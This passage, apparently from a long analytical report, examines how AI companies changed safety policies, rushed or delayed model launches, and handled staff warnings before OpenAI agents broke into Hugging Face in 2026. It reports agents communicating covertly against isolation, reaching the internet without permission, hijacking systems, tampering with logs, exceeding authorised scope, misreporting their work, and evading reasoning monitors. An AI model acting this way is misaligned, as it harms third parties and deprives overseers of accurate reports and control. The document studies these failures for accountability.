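| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause (February 2026) | Yes, by its own account | Yes, with reasons | A promise to delay in two situations |
| OpenAI relaxes its rule on testing fine-tuned models (April 2025) | Unclear | In the text, but not in the list of changes | Extra measures if there is reason to suspect a large gain in ability |
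| OpenAI narrows the access it had promised to outside assessors (November 2026) | No, the change came as it carried out the promise | It published the terms but didn't mention the original pledge | Access to some internal resources |

In May 2025, just as its security standard was about to become binding, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model, from the attackers the standard had to stop. The company explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that criminals were more likely to gain use of a dangerous model by tricking it into bypassing its safeguards. That argument about risk is reasonable, so the timing alone doesn't establish why Anthropic made the change, although the company narrowed the standard when doing so was most convenient.

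The timing of the February 2026 rewrite is also a concern, because Anthropic was changing its thresholds when it could no longer be sure which side of one it was on. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it decided that the model had not. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case on the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals, but not automatically a pause.

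The evidence for the table's fourth row is thinner. A former employee complained that OpenAI had left the change on fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose) off its list of changes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*. Under a footnote in the published framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have grown significantly. None of the twelve entries in the list of changes mentions this.

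When OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi takes this omission as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge, though he hopes he is wrong. When a company announces such a change, people at least know which promise it has dropped.

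Another useful test is whether the company learned something new or only met a difficulty it could have predicted. By this test, Anthropic's rewrite is partly a correction, because the company had to build and test models to discover how ambiguous its thresholds were. But anyone could have predicted in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when they don't. It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic openly withdrew a promise before it came due. That is better than breaking the promise secretly, but anyone who had relied on it would have been better off if Anthropic had kept it.

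### Rewriting that makes rules stricter

A company must be able to change its safety rules in order to tighten them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, after Astra had come close to that level in cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, which a company looking only for an easier rule would have avoided.

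OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, says that the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent for the company to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had expected to update the rules in advance, but it had left itself very little time to do so.

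Anthropic also revises its rules often, and issued four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026. One of them made the policy stricter by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. But frequent changes, even improvements, may leave a developer unsure which version applies to the model she is testing.

### What a weaker promise means for developers

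Anthropic says the old policy led its staff to build better safeguards, because they couldn't launch certain models without them. In version 3.0, it tries to keep some of this pressure by publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but the company promises to report its progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

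There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company aimed to find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but finished in October 2026. However, the company chose both the goal and the date, and missing the date wouldn't have delayed a launch, so this success is weak evidence of what happens when a safeguard and a release date conflict.

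In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It did so in November, postponing the main training of its next flagship model. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company was evidently still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge.

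But being free to pause is different from being required to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Under the old policy, an engineer who thought the safeguards weren't ready could point to a sentence that required the company to stop. Now she has to persuade executives that one of the two situations applies, or that stopping is worth the cost anyway. An engineer tempted to cut a corner also has a new excuse, because she can tell herself that the company changed its own rule when keeping it became too expensive.

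## Model launches that cut testing short and launches that were held back

Since 2024, AI companies have launched several models after short safety tests or with late safety documents, and for some launches it is disputed whether the company followed its own rules. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also postponed some work for safety reasons, to their own disadvantage. Evidence about the launches and the delays comes from company documents, journalists and watchdog groups, and outsiders have rarely seen the underlying test records.

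### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to test models for dangerous abilities before release, but set no minimum time for the tests. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. One source said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

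OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team confirmed to the Post that the tests took a week and said this had been long enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that a second analysis, finished after the launch, had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published in August 2024, rated the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" band. The framework allowed OpenAI to release models with a medium rating, so on that rating the company broke no written limit, but the safety team had too little time to check its work before the launch.

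Anthropic's lapses that year are known because the company reported them in October 2024, in its first review of how well it had followed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where staff should record changes to provisional tests. In some tests, staff might also have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

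Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most, because its models were well short of the danger thresholds and staff had used the extra three days to improve the tests. The weaker testing is potentially more serious than the late finish, since it could understate what the model can do. Anthropic didn't blame a launch date for any of the lapses. Its admission is good evidence that they happened, but there may have been others, because Anthropic did the checking itself.

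### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing periods to competition.

OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was balancing speed and thoroughness well. But automation helps less with finding unknown dangers. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

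METR confirmed part of the story, writing that it had tested o3 before the launch in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. OpenAI released the model on 16 April, the day after it published the new version of its framework. Like the old version, the new one set no minimum testing time, so short tests alone didn't break it.

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, and published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If it had, it was late only in reporting the tests. But the public was already using the model, and the promise would mean little if a company could avoid it by calling a release experimental.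 This is one of the better-documented cases because the dates are public.

xAI was late with the rules themselves. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out its findings. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. It launched Grok 4 in the meantime, when its staff had little more than a draft to follow.

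The fuller version of xAI's safety policy set an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when a user pressures it. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

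Gallagher objects that lying may be more dangerous in a model that takes actions on its own, as coding models do. A programmer who gives such a model a long task relies on its report of what it did. xAI might reasonably have written an exemption for coding models into its framework, but an exemption announced after the model failed looks like an excuse. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

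### Two disputes in February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable programming model at the time and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under the framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

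OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work on a task for a long time without help. The unsigned blog post *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going* reports that OpenAI said the model lacked this autonomy. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also admitted it had no robust way to test for it.

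OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that loses track of a task after ten minutes is less able to carry out a harmful plan of its own. But if the company can't reliably tell whether a model has long-range autonomy, it can't be confident that the safeguards are unnecessary. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both found the wording clear. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the launch, so OpenAI acted on its own reading.

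A week later Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published any, Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

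Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. That would explain the jump in the score, but the extra computing time that Deep Think spends on each question would also explain at least part of it. Google's second answer matters more. If Google ran new evaluations before launch, it may have followed its testing rule whichever model Deep Think was running on, and the remaining complaint would be that outsiders couldn't see the results. If it relied on the old evaluations, it left a large gain in performance untested.

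### OpenAI slows one Astra and shelves the next

OpenAI was more cautious at its next major cybersecurity threshold. In August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier laboratory publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

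OpenAI planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model hadn't accurately disclosed what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

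OpenAI had partly caused the problem by fixing earlier models' tendency to give up on difficult tasks. Jain said the new model was less "lazy" in this respect, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But a model that is less likely to give up may also keep going without a permission it needs.

The model's faults were bad for business as well as dangerous. A customer who hands over a long task needs to know whether the model finished it, so a false report makes the product worse even if nobody is in danger. OpenAI may therefore have shelved the model partly to protect its reputation with customers. The decision is still evidence that the planned launch date didn't determine whether OpenAI released the model, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that endangered only people who weren't its customers.

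OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. In its safety overview, OpenAI said the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Although GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's tests, it may still have had the kind of fault that stopped its successor.

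OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers who would have received GPT-6.1 in October waited two and a half to seven weeks for a replacement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that the release came just before Anthropic's stock market debut.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading staff's monitoring of its written reasoning. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and still slightly worse than GPT-6. Or OpenAI may have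 lowered its bar. To tell which, outsiders would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests.

### Anthropic postpones its next training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He presented the essay as a proposal for legislation, and the company's own steps as a demonstration that it believed in the proposal's principles. Anthropic's policy promises to delay in only two situations, and he didn't claim that either applied. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, so it delayed training to comply with a stricter rule than its policy contained.

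Some of the work required substantial resources. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior team leaders, to safety projects. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The fixes show effort, but they also mean that the company had been building frontier models on systems with thousands of unrepaired faults. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry.

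Besides postponing a training run, Anthropic had delayed the full internal use of an advanced model so that it could test and monitor it more, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. UA.News also reports that the company postponed the launch of some models. Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which sounds broader, but adds that Anthropic had continued to release updates to its best models in recent months.

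Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

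It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's announced pause in pretraining really set it back six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its computers for the later stages. Another replied that Anthropic was also giving up researchers' time. A third expected an employee to expose the company if the pause were a cover for speeding up development. Employees could do that only if they knew enough about the training schedule to notice and dared to speak.

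Like the shelving of GPT-6.1, the delay served commercial interests as well as safety. Better protection against theft is worth money to a company whose main asset is a set of files that a rival could copy. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Amodei's essay covered many other topics and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

### How the cases compare

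The table compares the cases. A "recent incident" is a publicly known failure of the company's own models or controls in the six months before the decision.

| Case | What the rule required | Did the rule settle the question? | Recent incident? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick, late or disputed** | | | | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests before release, with no minimum time | No | None known | Unnamed staff |
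| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Tests at fixed intervals | Yes, on timing | None known | Anthropic's own review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A safety report for significant new models | Disputed | None known | Public release dates |
| o3, April 2025 | Tests before release, with no minimum time | No | None known | Unnamed testers, partly confirmed by METR |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release above 50% on a lying test | Yes, as written | Yes, unauthorised change to Grok in May | xAI's published score |
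| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards at the High level | Disputed | None known | OpenAI's safety report |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material gain | Disputed | None known | Google's answers to a watchdog |
| **Held back** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Mostly | Yes, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
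| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An internal bar for honesty and staying within scope | No published limit | Yes, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A new internal standard | No published limit | Yes, its models had breached three organisations | Anthropic's chief executive |

Ten cases are too few to separate this many possible causes, and the sample includes only cases that became public. Critics and unnamed staff exposed most of the problems in the launches that cut testing short, while the companies themselves announced the delays. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own pauses when they called for tighter rules. Being able to use delays in this way gives companies a good reason to publicise them that doesn't apply to rushed tests.

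If the public learns of a larger share of safety delays than of rushed tests, delays can look much more common relative to rushed launches than they are. Suppose companies rush the tests for 20 launches and postpone five others for safety reasons. If journalists discover five of the rushed tests and the companies announce four of the delays, the public hears about nearly as many delays as rushed launches, even though rushing was four times as common.

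The groups also differ in date. Every case in the first group happened by February 2026, and every case in the second happened between August and November that year. In between, models became better at hacking, several broke into other companies' systems, employees organised, and politicians took more interest. Any of these changes could have made both companies more cautious, so a pattern in the table may only reflect the later date.

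### Clear rules and recent incidents

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model's result of 71.9% exceeded the 50% limit in the company's own framework. In two of the three delayed launches, the company applied a standard that outsiders couldn't read. Clear rules therefore seem to have been neither sufficient nor necessary for a company to hold back a model. They did make xAI's breach easy to detect, since anyone could compare the two figures. Nobody can say whether one week of testing was too little for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's framework named no minimum.

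OpenAI's two cybersecurity decisions are a better comparison because the company and the framework were the same. OpenAI launched in February under a rule whose wording it considered ambiguous, but slowed down in August when a rule plainly required safeguards during development. This fits the idea that developers are more likely to follow clear rules, but OpenAI may also have slowed down because the Critical level represents a much greater danger, or because of the Hugging Face attack in July.

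A clear rule can also shift pressure onto the decision about whether a model has crossed the line, because people have more reason to dispute that when the consequence is certain and costly. Holden Karnofsky helped to design Anthropic's original policy, which contained the pledge to pause. Gallagher's article quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

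Companies can also make a rule easy to follow by requiring little. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for complying with it. Gallagher describes the document as defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Following such a document perfectly would not show whether a company's staff resist a launch date.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that became public between July and September 2026. Anthropic made its disclosure after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, denied that any incident had caused the training delay. That could be true in the narrow sense that no incident happened in November, but the earlier breaches could still have persuaded executives that the old standard was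 too low.

A visible failure changes the beliefs that the earlier examples depended on. An engineer who thought there was a 1% chance that a fault would cause serious harm will raise that estimate after watching agents break into another company. Executives may also expect more blame for a second failure than for a first, since they can no longer say that nobody foresaw it.

Two cases don't fit the pattern of companies delaying launches after a recent incident. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about three months after somebody changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, though that incident was embarrassing rather than destructive and didn't involve the coding model. In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were published. Executives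 may be more willing to wait when they know they can't correct a mistake after launch, whether or not there has been a recent incident.

### Outside scrutiny, rivals and products already on sale

Outside scrutiny came too late to influence most of the launches in the first group. The Post's report on GPT-4o appeared about two months after the launch, and the Midas Project published its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex five days after that model came out. By the autumn of 2026, journalists and politicians were watching the companies before they decided whether to go ahead. METR had interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined its internal data weeks before the company announced its delay. Amodei had also publicly called for a slower pace in September, so if Anthropic had started its next training run on schedule, people would have asked why it wasn't slowing down.

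Still, according to the published accounts, OpenAI's own tests found the faults in GPT-6.1. Scrutiny may have made it harder to launch the model anyway, but only if staff ran the tests properly and reported the results. If the safety team had been as short of time as its predecessors were with GPT-4o, executives might have had no result to act on.

A company also loses less from a delay if it has something similar to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6 Astra's successor less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra and a week after launching two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale during its delay. The delayed model wouldn't have gone on sale for months anyway.

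But the companies in the first group also had products to sell. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 Turbo for another few weeks in May 2024, and Google already had an earlier version of Deep Think. Having an existing product makes a delay less damaging to the business, but it doesn't give executives a reason to delay. It may matter most when something else, such as a failed test, has already made them hesitate.

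A delay also hurts a developer less when its rivals slow down too, as in Han and colleagues' model of the race. When Anthropic announced its postponement, OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic was giving up. None of these cases shows what either company would do with a finished model if its current products were falling behind and its rivals had not slowed down.

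## The staff warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. After the attack, OpenAI slowed one Astra model and shelved another. Outsiders rarely learn both that staff warned a company before an accident and how the company responded. The evidence here is a newspaper's account of internal messages, OpenAI's own reports, and a short outside investigation of how the agents behaved.

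### The warning and what followed

The New York Times revealed the emails on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper viewed the messages but paraphrased them. It named neither the employees, who weren't authorised to speak publicly, nor the executives who replied. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols after the exchange.

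Two employees also told The New York Times that workers had for months raised concerns about testing, including a lack of monitoring. They said the company dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly.

The table lists the warning alongside later events. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day.

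| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| "Months before" the attack | Two employees email executives about monitoring | Executives reply that tests must move quickly |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle incidents still don't know about the board in early July |
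| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert during a hacking test | On-call staff trace it to agents using the message board and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared software store | Staff find that agents had taken control of it, repair it and restart the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice |
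| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without naming a culprit | OpenAI traces it to its own agents on the 20th and says so publicly on the 21st |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports on the 26th | OpenAI pauses some training |
| September | OpenAI's latest model gets past the new safeguards | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |

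The outside investigators, two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the reports came out. OpenAI said the work had caused significant cost and delay. A pause in September came after the company found that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards to reach the internet. A review of past activity also found other unauthorised internet access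 that nobody had noticed.

The pauses suggest that OpenAI could have tolerated a launch delay when the two employees wrote. But after July, an attack had already happened, which gave executives a much stronger reason to delay than an emailed warning had.

### What the emails show and what is inferred

If the newspaper paraphrased the emails fairly, executives heard a concern about monitoring and gave the release schedule as their reason for continuing. The emails do not show that they ignored a warning about this particular attack.

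The newspaper doesn't specify what kind of monitoring the employees asked for, so it may differ from the kind that was missing in July. OpenAI has since said that its monitors of models' written reasoning didn't run on the tests that led to the attack, which fits the complaint. But a company security tool did monitor the research systems, and it raised the alerts in June and July.

It is also uncertain whether a release date affected the July tests. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. A rush to launch other models could have left the whole testing system poorly monitored, including tests of models with no launch date, but the reply the newspaper described was about models with launch dates.

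The emails also do not show that the executives knew agents were misbehaving. They were sent two months before the attack, which would be early or mid-May. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May, and the internal team noticed the activity about two weeks later. The executives may have replied before there was anything for monitors to find.

The warning may look more exceptional in hindsight than it was. If staff send executives 40 warnings a year and one precedes a serious accident, a newspaper will probably hear about only that one. Readers then can't tell whether executives dismissed a well-founded warning or failed to pick it out from many weaker ones.

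### Whether anyone broke a rule

Based on the public evidence, staff who ran a hacking test without a reasoning monitor probably didn't break any monitoring rule, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have required one at the time. After the attack, OpenAI announced that it now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Before then, it monitored many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but according to the technical report, research work had received less attention.

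OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have required safeguards during the tests only if the company had rated the prototype Critical, a rating it first gave to Astra. The incident reports don't establish whether the prototype would have reached that level.

Compliance with the rules for responding to alerts is harder to judge, because OpenAI's reports don't set out what its AI Safety Incident Response Plan required in June. After the attack, OpenAI said it needed clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, so the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have had no instruction to stop it. But OpenAI also said it was improving how it puts the plan into practice, so staff may also have departed from the plan.

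The executives' reply looks like a decision to accept a risk, which executives can normally do when no rule forbids it. There was apparently no monitoring rule to waive, so the reply wasn't strictly a waiver. OpenAI hasn't published any record of who accepted the risk, how they described it or how long they meant to accept it. If executives made the decision only by answering an email, nobody had to reconsider it when the agents began misusing the system in May.

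WIRED reported in August that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the attack, and that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. Neither step is a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that no written rule required the monitoring and executives chose to go without it. OpenAI may instead have broken an internal rule that outsiders haven't seen.

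### Whether more monitoring would have caught the agents

OpenAI says the reasoning monitors it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the two employees had asked for such monitors and got them, the company might have prevented the attack.

Wijk and colleagues provide independent evidence that a monitor would have had plenty to find. They report that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least 20% of the agents they studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. These agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer and didn't seem interested in hiding their reasoning. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications, but OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect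 the logs its monitors see.

OpenAI's claim is still weaker than it sounds. The company had improved the monitors used in its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack. If the August system benefited from that work, its success partly reflects what OpenAI had already learned from the attack. The monitors available in the spring might have missed more. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task.

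Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also questions whether reasoning monitors are a particularly effective defence. It cites Greenblatt's point that these agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, which future agents might not do. That is a serious problem for monitoring later models, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left these agents unmonitored.

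OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards during the tests, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack, and a filter that blocks hacking would have interfered with that measurement. But monitoring doesn't require blocking anything, so that reason doesn't justify going without it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called checking agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). He has a grievance because his company was attacked, but checking logs is a modest step.

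Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI's security tool raised one on 27 June, and the people who investigated it found the message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software store, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed and failed to act on.

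If, hypothetically, a new monitor had a 90% chance of spotting the agents and the staff who received its alert had a 50% chance of stopping the test, there would have been only a 45% chance of preventing the attack. Monitoring would probably have improved OpenAI's chances, especially since the agents' written reasoning is harder to mistake for harmless activity than unusual network traffic. But the June alert is good evidence that monitoring alone might not have been enough.

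### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In the comments the newspaper printed, he didn't dispute the emails or the reply.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", meaning early July, according to WIRED. His statement is compatible with the earlier alert, because the staff who saw the message board in May and June apparently didn't pass on its significance. When WIRED asked why they hadn't, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

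OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary of the same date that they "should have". The summary comes closer to admitting fault, but both passages concern the agents' activity, not the employees' emails.

Neither investigation set out to examine how executives treated staff warnings. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing its processes separately. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI, mostly examining events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier training incidents. So no independent check of the newspaper's account against the full correspondence has been published.

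### Deadlines and commercial reward

Deadline pressure is the cause with the most direct evidence, because the executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason for moving quickly. In most of the earlier cases, outsiders had to infer a deadline's influence from the timing of events. But the release date could also have been an excuse, since executives who thought the monitoring was unnecessary might have found it easier to cite the schedule than to argue with two worried employees.

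Hurry could also explain why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, but the company's reports don't link the restart to a launch. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about, and its leaders didn't understand how the agents had been working together. They may have restarted the tests because they thought they had solved the problem.

The executives' reply, as reported, mentions only the date, so the effect of the deadline can't be separated from the effect of the commercial reward for meeting it. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told The New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Saxe was giving an outside expert's impression, which isn't evidence of what the executives were thinking. To test the role of reward, researchers would need to know what the executives stood to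 gain from the launch and whether they treated monitoring differently when less money was at stake.

Monitoring also costs money. If the employees had asked for something like the monitoring OpenAI later introduced, executives would have had to delay tests or take computers from other work. The disruption would have been immediate, while the benefit depended on an accident that might never happen.

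### Punishment and the belief that warnings help

The expected-cost model barely applies here if no rule was broken. Executives face no penalty for skipping an optional step, so a higher penalty for breaches wouldn't have changed the reply. A rule requiring monitoring might have, but the case can't show whether executives would have followed it close to a launch, or how OpenAI would have treated an engineer who delayed the tests on her own initiative. The three dismissals in October were over alleged mishandling of information, so they don't show how OpenAI would have treated her.

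There is better evidence about whether staff expected warnings to work. The two employees evidently thought monitoring was worth having and that executives might listen, or they wouldn't have written. The reply gave them a reason to expect less from the next warning, but we don't know whether it stopped anyone from raising concerns. The team that saw the message board in May may have kept quiet because earlier concerns had changed nothing, but it may also have misjudged what it saw or not known whom to tell. Outsiders don't know when the emails were sent, so they can't tell whether the team could have known about the reply.

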